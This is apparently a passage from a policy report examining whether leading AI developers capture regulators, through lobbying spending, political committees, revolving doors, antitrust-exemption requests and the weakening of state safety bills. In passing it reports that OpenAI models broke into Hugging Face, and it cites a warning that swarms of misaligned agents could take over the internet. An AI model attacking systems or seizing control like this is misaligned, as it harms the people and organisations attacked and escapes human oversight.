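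In comments of equal length, companies cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many as companies did, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies captured agencies by overwhelming them with technical information. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate, while companies relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as companies, possibly because companies leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

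The team found no reliable difference in how often companies and other organisations cited their own work, though it had also expected companies to do so more often. A small group of 38 organisations (13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations) produced 55% of self-citations. Of companies' self-citations, 64% were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

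Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information. That seems right for citations, but a frontier developer's main advantage is what it knows about its own models, which it can assert without citing anything. The 709 comments in the business category also came from companies of every kind, so the averages may not describe the few that train frontier models. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including private meetings, which a study of citations in public comments does not cover.

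### Lobbying

US companies that spend more than a minimum amount on federal lobbying must report their spending and the subjects they raised every quarter. Anthropic first registered in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that it spent $50,000 or more that summer. The table shows how spending has grown since the start of 2025. The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), the second-quarter figures from Quartz (2026), and the third-quarter figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

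| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| January to March 2026 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July to September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

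The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has grown slowly from an already high $5.1 million in the same quarter of 2023, and much of it concerns privacy, children's safety and other matters besides AI. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists employed by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress.

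Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Such totals probably include clients who want stricter rules for AI companies, since record labels and groups representing older people have also listed AI in their filings, but these clients are a minority. Industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels that year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

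The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, calculated that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. Different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why the total exceeds the sum of the filings, so the lower figure is safer.

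The greater limitation is that companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on but not their positions. Anthropic's third-quarter filing listed a children's online safety bill, export controls, the order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a proposal to make data centres bear electricity costs that households now pay. OpenAI's filing listed cybersecurity evaluations, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. These lists do not show whether either company wanted stricter or looser rules. Some of the spending also has little to do with model safety. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

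### Rival committees in the 2026 elections

Donors' goals are easier to see in election spending, because political committees usually announce whom they support and why. Most of the AI money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

*November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, the largest of the AI industry's political committees, had raised over $100 million by November 2025. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The committee generally opposes AI regulation, and an affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state laws. Meta set up two committees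 and promised one of them "tens of millions" to support state candidates friendly to AI.

The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026, while the co-founder of Anthropic's main competitor was funding candidates who oppose regulation. Opponents of regulation had more money. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that all the money is on their side, which overlooks Public First.

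The political committee Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. It began a multimillion-dollar campaign against him in November 2025. The governor still signed the act the following month. The campaign may have affected the final text or made legislators elsewhere more cautious, but testing either idea would require evidence from inside the legislative negotiations.

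Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll does not measure the committees' effect, since many voters were worried about electricity bills and construction near their homes. A legislator's later votes would not prove influence either, because donors choose candidates who already agree with them.

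### Moves between government and companies

Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and the technology industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official still owned a stake in a company while in office.

Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders. He lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up his case independently. The final act's exemption for openly licensed models does help Mistral, which releases open models. But the French government had its own reasons to protect the country's leading AI developer, so it is hard to tell how much O influenced the result.

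Another expert recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum for senators. They were its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its founder, Bill Gates, whom Schumer would probably have invited in any case.

Other moves between government and the AI industry are publicly documented. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the office that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. That year Michael Kratsios left Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, to direct the White House science office. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the 2023 AI summit as Britain's prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. The conditions on his appointments barred him from lobbying the British government for two years after he left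 office.

Wei and colleagues' experts disagreed about how much this matters. Several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, since companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. One said that offices with technically trained staff, some of whom companies help to fund, are less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. That could mean the staff protect the industry, or that they recognise unworkable proposals. A researcher could learn more by comparing the decisions officials made shortly before joining a company with those of colleagues in the same office who stayed.

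### Matching requests to changes in the text

To show that companies changed a policy, a researcher needs its successive drafts and the dated requests that companies made between them. The work is simple in principle but laborious, because the researcher must list every change that companies, civil society groups and academics asked for, then record which of each group's requests appear in the next draft.

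Suppose companies ask for 40 changes and get 20 (50%), while civil society groups ask for 40 and get 8 (20%). This would suggest that companies have more influence, but they may have asked mostly for small corrections that any drafter would accept. A researcher would therefore have to sort the requests by importance, ideally without knowing who made them, and check whether drafters had already planned a change before anyone requested it. The companies' rejected requests are as informative as their accepted ones. Even if the result were clear, a critic would still have to argue that the changes harmed the public.

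Similar studies of other federal rules have had mixed results. Tran and colleagues review studies by Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors, who found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 rules found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments to protect themselves in court, so a citation is poor evidence of influence.

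Research on AI has lagged partly because there has been little to compare. Many of the consultations that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to a regulation. State bills and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offer more to compare, because both went through several published versions. Birhane and colleagues cite a complaint that the code became weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. To test this, a researcher would have to find out who asked for each deletion, when they asked, and what reason the drafters gave. Some will have asked in private meetings, which the researcher would have to trace through freedom-of-information requests. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory has already used such requests to obtain documents on lobbying over the AI Act.

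## The argument that safety rules protect the leading companies

In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*. He meant that the company uses public alarm to win strict rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can. This is Stigler's theory of entry barriers applied to AI, and it makes four claims:

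1. The leading developers ask for regulation.
2. Most of the cost of complying is fixed, so it weighs more on small companies.
3. The rivals who suffer most are start-ups and developers of open-weight models.
4. The companies want this result, or the harm to competition exceeds the gain in safety.

The fourth claim, that the companies worked for the result and that it harmed the public, is the hardest to prove, and Carpenter and Moss's test requires both parts.

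### What the companies have asked for

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to regulate the industry. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the development of models above a certain capability level and could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Independent experts would audit the models. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

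A licence is a strong entry barrier, because a company without one can't operate at all. But when California's legislature took up something close to licensing in SB 1047, OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Newsom to veto it. The bill required risk management similar to what Altman had called for in Congress, according to Salvaggio (2026) in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.

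In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal law within eight days of each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares whether each would allow the sale of a model that fails its tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, the outside evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment.

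Both companies asked for more in September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do. He wanted the rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also endorsed four California bills, writing that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of the bills.

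Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do once it became more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

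- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

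Amodei did not ask for a halt, but he wrote that an extra year or two would now be valuable. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how to control them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the government could block models it judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

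The first claim is therefore true, though "asking for regulation" covers very different requests. A licensing requirement can exclude a newcomer, and an audit costs it money, but a waiting period that applies only to the most advanced models slows the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up.

### Sacks's challenge and Trump's reply

Sacks answered the September essay the next day, after Altman had agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Sacks told the two executives to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission, and he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also argued that they had commercial reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack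 would expose them to product-liability claims and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. He said he would take a refusal to slow down without their preferred regulation as proof of attempted regulatory capture.

The companies have slowed down on their own, but only by weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A delay of a year or two would be much harder for one company to bear, and would do less for safety if its competitors carried on. A factory owner can sincerely support a pollution limit for the whole industry but be unwilling to fit expensive filters alone. Sacks's challenge therefore tests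 how much a company will sacrifice by itself, which is worth knowing, but a refusal would not show that its request for a common rule was insincere.

The cartel charge is stronger because companies can have the same incentives to join a safety agreement as to form a cartel. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year developing better models, and customers choose whichever is ahead. If both cut spending to $10 billion, neither gains on the other and each saves $10 billion. If only one cuts, it falls behind. Each would therefore welcome an enforceable agreement to slow down, whether it cared about safety, profit or both. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that an agreed slowdown would let companies that lose money cut investment without fear of a more aggressive competitor. It compares the plan with one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric,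 promoted during the Depression, under which trade associations would have kept prices high.

Saving money explains OpenAI's interest better than Anthropic's. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic had had two profitable quarters in a row by September. Anthropic might have gained in another way, because if everyone slows down equally, the company in front stays in front. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Elon Musk responded favourably, as Altman had, even though Musk's company xAI was behind and losing money.

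Critics also disagree about the market that the companies supposedly want to protect. Sacks says that two companies dominate it and that their lead may be growing. The R Street Institute says that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A leading company has much more reason to want a barrier to competitors if R Street is right, though it could still profit from a slower race if Sacks is.

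On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Industries do ask for regulation, as the airlines did before 1938, but they ask for rules they expect to survive. The AI companies might have meant rules of that kind, or they might have accepted real losses to avoid worse ones. Altman wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Trump's objection also undercuts Sacks's, since rules that bankrupted the leading companies could not protect them from competition.

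### The proposed antitrust exemption

Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including price-fixing and most plain deals to limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

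Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models would probably be lawful under antitrust law. A promise between competitors to delay their next models is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. One developer has said publicly that it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare treats such a coordinated pause as the most serious form of the antitrust problem. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and the case for a coordinated pause sounds uncomfortably like that claim.

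Legal uncertainty can also discourage cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when they clearly benefit the public. One remedy, proposed in another Lawfare essay, needs no new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

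Other lawyers think existing law is clear enough. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, mentions several who cited an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that competitors may share information about cybersecurity. Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver for such talks. Safety talks therefore need little or no exemption, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about joint limits on the pace of development, which probably do need one.

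Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in mid-September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By 7 October, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations.

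Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said on 15 September that companies asking for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time set off all his alarm bells. His reasoning is economically sound, because newcomers can overtake a cartel that slows down without barriers to entry, and barriers without a cartel still leave the established companies competing with one another. With both, they could slow down and keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

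Congress could avoid most of this by setting the limits itself. Companies that obey a statute have made no agreement with one another, so they need no exemption to comply. They may also lobby together for the statute, because the Supreme Court decided in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint campaigns for legislation. The railways in that case had campaigned for laws against their competitors, the truckers. A statutory limit could still favour the leading companies, but legislators would at least have to vote for it in public, and smaller developers could object before it took effect.

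### What a fixed cost does at different sizes

Suppose safety testing, reports and an outside audit cost every covered company $5 million a year. A law might apply to all developers, or only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is the threshold for California's heavier duties.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share with a $500 million threshold |
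|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without a threshold, the smallest company pays 2,000 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest, which is what critics fear. A threshold removes this cost for small companies but not for mid-sized ones. A company just above the threshold pays the same $5 million as one with $20 billion in revenue, but 40 times as large a share of its revenue. Mid-sized companies may be the most likely to challenge the leaders, so a threshold doesn't fully answer the argument, but it does reduce the worst case from half of a company's revenue to 1%.

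Crossing the threshold can also slightly reduce a company's profit. If a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million in new sales to cover the $5 million, so it would make less profit at $510 million in revenue than at $499 million. A slow-growing company might hold back to stay under the threshold, but the effect on a fast-growing one would be brief. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annual revenue pace rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and at that speed a company would get from $500 million to $525 million in about a week. Legislators could reduce the incentive to hold back by phasing in duties as revenue grows.

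California's law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large technology company can't escape the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. A start-up that sells itself to such a company takes on those duties too if its model is above the computing threshold.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue can be misleading, however, when a company lives on investors' money. Training a model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at their full rated speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost at least $56 million. For a start-up with $10 million in sales, the $5 million compliance cost is half of sales but at most 9% of the computing bill for that one run. The main barrier to entry for such a company is the cost of computing, and safety rules add a little to it.

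The $5 million is only an illustration, and some forms of oversight cost far more. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Kahn reports for Anthropic. The same contract would take 40% of the revenue of a company that makes $500 million a year. A smaller developer would need a smaller team because it has fewer models to check, and nobody has forced Anthropic to spend this much. But if a law made evaluation on this scale the minimum, it would be a serious barrier for companies just above the threshold. The cost of embedded evaluators therefore matters much more to competition than the cost of writing a safety report.

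Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, contrasts such fixed costs with product liability in a Townhall column that he says Anthropic's own model mostly wrote. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost the leading companies more, and he notes that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention it. His point about which rules the companies propose is fair, but liability is a poor substitute for inspecting small developers, because a company with $10 million can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster and so has less reason to prevent one.

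### Which competitors the rules would reach

Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and pointed to exemptions based on revenue and training costs. Lehane made similar promises for OpenAI. The laws in force partly match these statements. California's law doesn't apply to most start-ups, which build applications on other companies' models or train small ones of their own.

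Whether safety rules protect the leading companies depends largely on whether a law defines the frontier as a fixed level of capability or as whatever is most advanced at the time. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a law made companies wait three months before using a model to build its successor. If it applied only to the most advanced models of the moment, the leaders would wait, their followers would not, and the gap could shrink to one month. If it applied to every model above a fixed capability, the followers would also have to wait once they reached that level, and the gap would return to four months. Followers also learn from the leaders' models, so delaying the leaders would probably slow them too. Still, the moving definition fits Amodei's claim to favour smaller competitors, while the fixed one is closer to Lehane's capability-based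 rules and better at containing a dangerous capability, so the choice involves a trade-off between competition and safety.

Open-weight developers are a separate group from small companies. Meta, whose open models Erickson considers the most exposed to new rules, made over $60 billion in profit in 2025 and could afford any available audit. It would suffer most from rules it could not satisfy by spending money, such as a duty to monitor or withdraw a model after release. Amodei has said that he wants rules that leave room for open weights while addressing their particular risks, and Lehane has said that frontier policy should not become open-weights policy "by another name". Neither statement explains how a developer could take responsibility for a model that thousands of people have copied.

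The public would lose useful tools if rules drove out open models. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to investigate the July attack because their safeguards prevented broad work on cybersecurity. It used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. A rule that made American equivalents of GLM impossible would have hurt Hugging Face without stopping the attackers.

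Large open-weight developers also have a commercial reason to oppose regulation, because without it they would avoid compliance costs and any responsibility for copies of their models. The leading companies may likewise have a commercial reason to support it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed with Trump that there was excessive alarm about AI. Nvidia sells chips to both sides and would sell fewer if development slowed. Since there are financial interests on both sides, they can't be a reason to discredit only one.

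American safety rules are a weak barrier against Chinese developers, since American law does not govern how they train their models. Other measures that Amodei supports would hurt Chinese developers directly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. There is a stronger case for calling these measures a barrier to entry than for calling audits one, because they target identifiable rivals whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's. They also have a national-security purpose that many people with no stake in Anthropic support.

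### Whether the companies want a barrier

SB 1047 gave OpenAI a good opportunity to keep newcomers out in 2024, but OpenAI opposed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so an established company could have met its requirements while a well-funded challenger struggled with them. Nemitz (2026) notes in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* that Altman had also threatened in 2023 to stop operating in the European Union if OpenAI could not comply with the AI Act. Nemitz suspects OpenAI of both fighting meaningful oversight and designing a barrier that only large companies can cross. The record supports the first suspicion better. Both are possible if OpenAI accepts rules that burden it little, such as audits, and resists those that burden it more, such as liability, but that is still different from seeking rules because they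 hurt competitors.

Anthropic's record is less clear. It has supported stronger government powers than OpenAI has, including the power to block a release, which could serve as a barrier to competitors. But Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed was an industry draft that would have limited those powers. A company that wanted government approval to keep out competitors would be unlikely to back such a bill.

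Warnings can also be both sincere and profitable. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, years before he had a company to protect. That is fair evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's interests affect which remedies he prefers. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the head of the leading company, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, decide the pace. The R Street Institute goes further and argues that sincere advocates produce the same result as cynical ones if the rules they support raise smaller firms' costs.

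A reputation for safety can be worth money even without any law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told AP that the leading companies are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chip suppliers (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, published in the Los Angeles Times). This marketing might hurt smaller competitors, but it becomes a matter of regulatory capture only if it changes public policy.

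Even if the companies do gain, the public may gain more. Suppose that five companies each spend $5 million a year on compliance, $25 million in all, and that compliance might prevent an accident costing $200 billion, which is within the range of Amodei's warning. The rule would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of the accident by one in 8,000. Lost competition could cost far more than compliance. If customers spend $100 billion a year on AI and a barrier kept prices 5% higher, they would lose $5 billion a year, and the rule would have to reduce the chance by one in 40 to make up for that loss. An audit requirement that exempts companies below $500 million in revenue is unlikely to raise prices that much, but a government licence easily could if it were combined with an antitrust exemption that let the leading companies agree on their pace.

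## Weak rules and pre-emption as a form of capture

Critics also accuse the leading developers of nearly the reverse of what Sacks alleged. They say the companies support regulation to get a mild law passed, then use it to block stronger ones. Carpenter and Moss would call this corrosive capture. Comparing successive drafts of the bills helps to test this charge, though a change that weakens a bill can also improve it.

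### What California and New York took out

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Before training a covered model, the bill required developers to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

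OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Meta objected that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. Google also sent Wiener its concerns. People with less at stake disagreed about the bill too. *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (Myrow, 2024) quotes the Stanford professor Andrew Ng, who said that developers could not know what the bill expected of them, and reports that Elon Musk defended it.

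Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. In July 2024 it asked him to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener largely did both in August and said publicly that he had accepted a number of the company's amendments. The link between a request and a change is rarely this clear, and here it is clear because the drafter confirmed it. It is arguable whether the public lost by these changes. A lawsuit can prevent a disaster only if it is brought beforehand, but in 2024 a court would have had little agreed science with which to judge a developer's precautions.

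Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of where they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. None of the companies had complained that it covered too little. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, a point closer to OpenAI's argument. The companies openly sought this outcome, but it is unclear from the record how much their letters mattered.

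Newsom then appointed a panel of academics and other experts, and Wiener drew on its advice for a new bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June. Governor Hochul proposed replacing much of its text with California's, and in December she signed it on the understanding that legislators would then pass agreed changes, as New York governors can do.

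| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
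| Highest fines | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

The most important loss is the ban on release. SB 1047 would have let the state punish a company for releasing a dangerous model, while SB 53 lets it punish a company for failing to publish a plan, breaking its own plan, or misreporting. The fines are also smaller. For a model trained with $500 million of compute, the maximum fine for a first offence under SB 1047 would have been $50 million, 50 times the maximum under SB 53.

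SB 53 did require developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Some people with no obvious stake in a weak law preferred it. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53's "respect for technical reality". Charlie Bullock of LawAI also approves of the light touch, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives an example of its drawbacks. xAI complies by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

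The lack of an audit requirement is harder to defend as an improvement. Newsom's panel had recommended "trust but verify", which Anthropic cited when it endorsed SB 53, and early versions of the bill included outside audits. Legislators removed them in early September 2025, shortly before the endorsement. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill. Trade groups were still lobbying against the whole bill, so they are the obvious suspects for the removal of the audits. A dated request to remove them would be much better evidence of who was responsible.

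The New York case allows a clearer before-and-after comparison, because the same bill changed within six months. In June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill allowed multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, and by the end of the year the maximum fine had fallen by 90%. But many others also criticised the bill, and Hochul's wish to match California explains the new figures just as well. The amended bill also went beyond California's law in places, keeping its 72-hour deadline and giving New York's financial regulator the power to write detailed rules. Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed version. On the proof standard, policy clearly moved towards what the industry wanted, but the evidence that a developer caused the change is circumstantial.

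A company can use one state's law to argue against another's. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the AI provisions in a Massachusetts bill and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois. This is close to what critics predict, although Illinois has the strictest audit rule of the three states with frontier laws, so OpenAI didn't choose the weakest example. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill.

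### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Companies' drafts seldom become public, and this one shows what a developer wants more clearly than a speech would. It would require developers to test their strongest models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluators. Many safety advocates still attacked it, mainly by comparing it with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

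| Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers? | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Evaluators that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can halt a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, by an order that takes effect at once | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request |
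| How does a court treat the department's view? | It can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or unlawful | It decides every question "without deference" |
| Can the department set safety standards? | Yes, minimum requirements for safety frameworks, with yearly review | No |
| Which state rules would give way? | Risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | The same three, and any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

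Bullock, whom Hashim (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that under self-certification evaluators would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) notes that the companies could pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the findings. That condition only partly helps, because an evaluator who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. FRONTIER shares some of this weakness, because it requires licensed evaluators only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers could hire any competent auditor in whom they had no financial interest.

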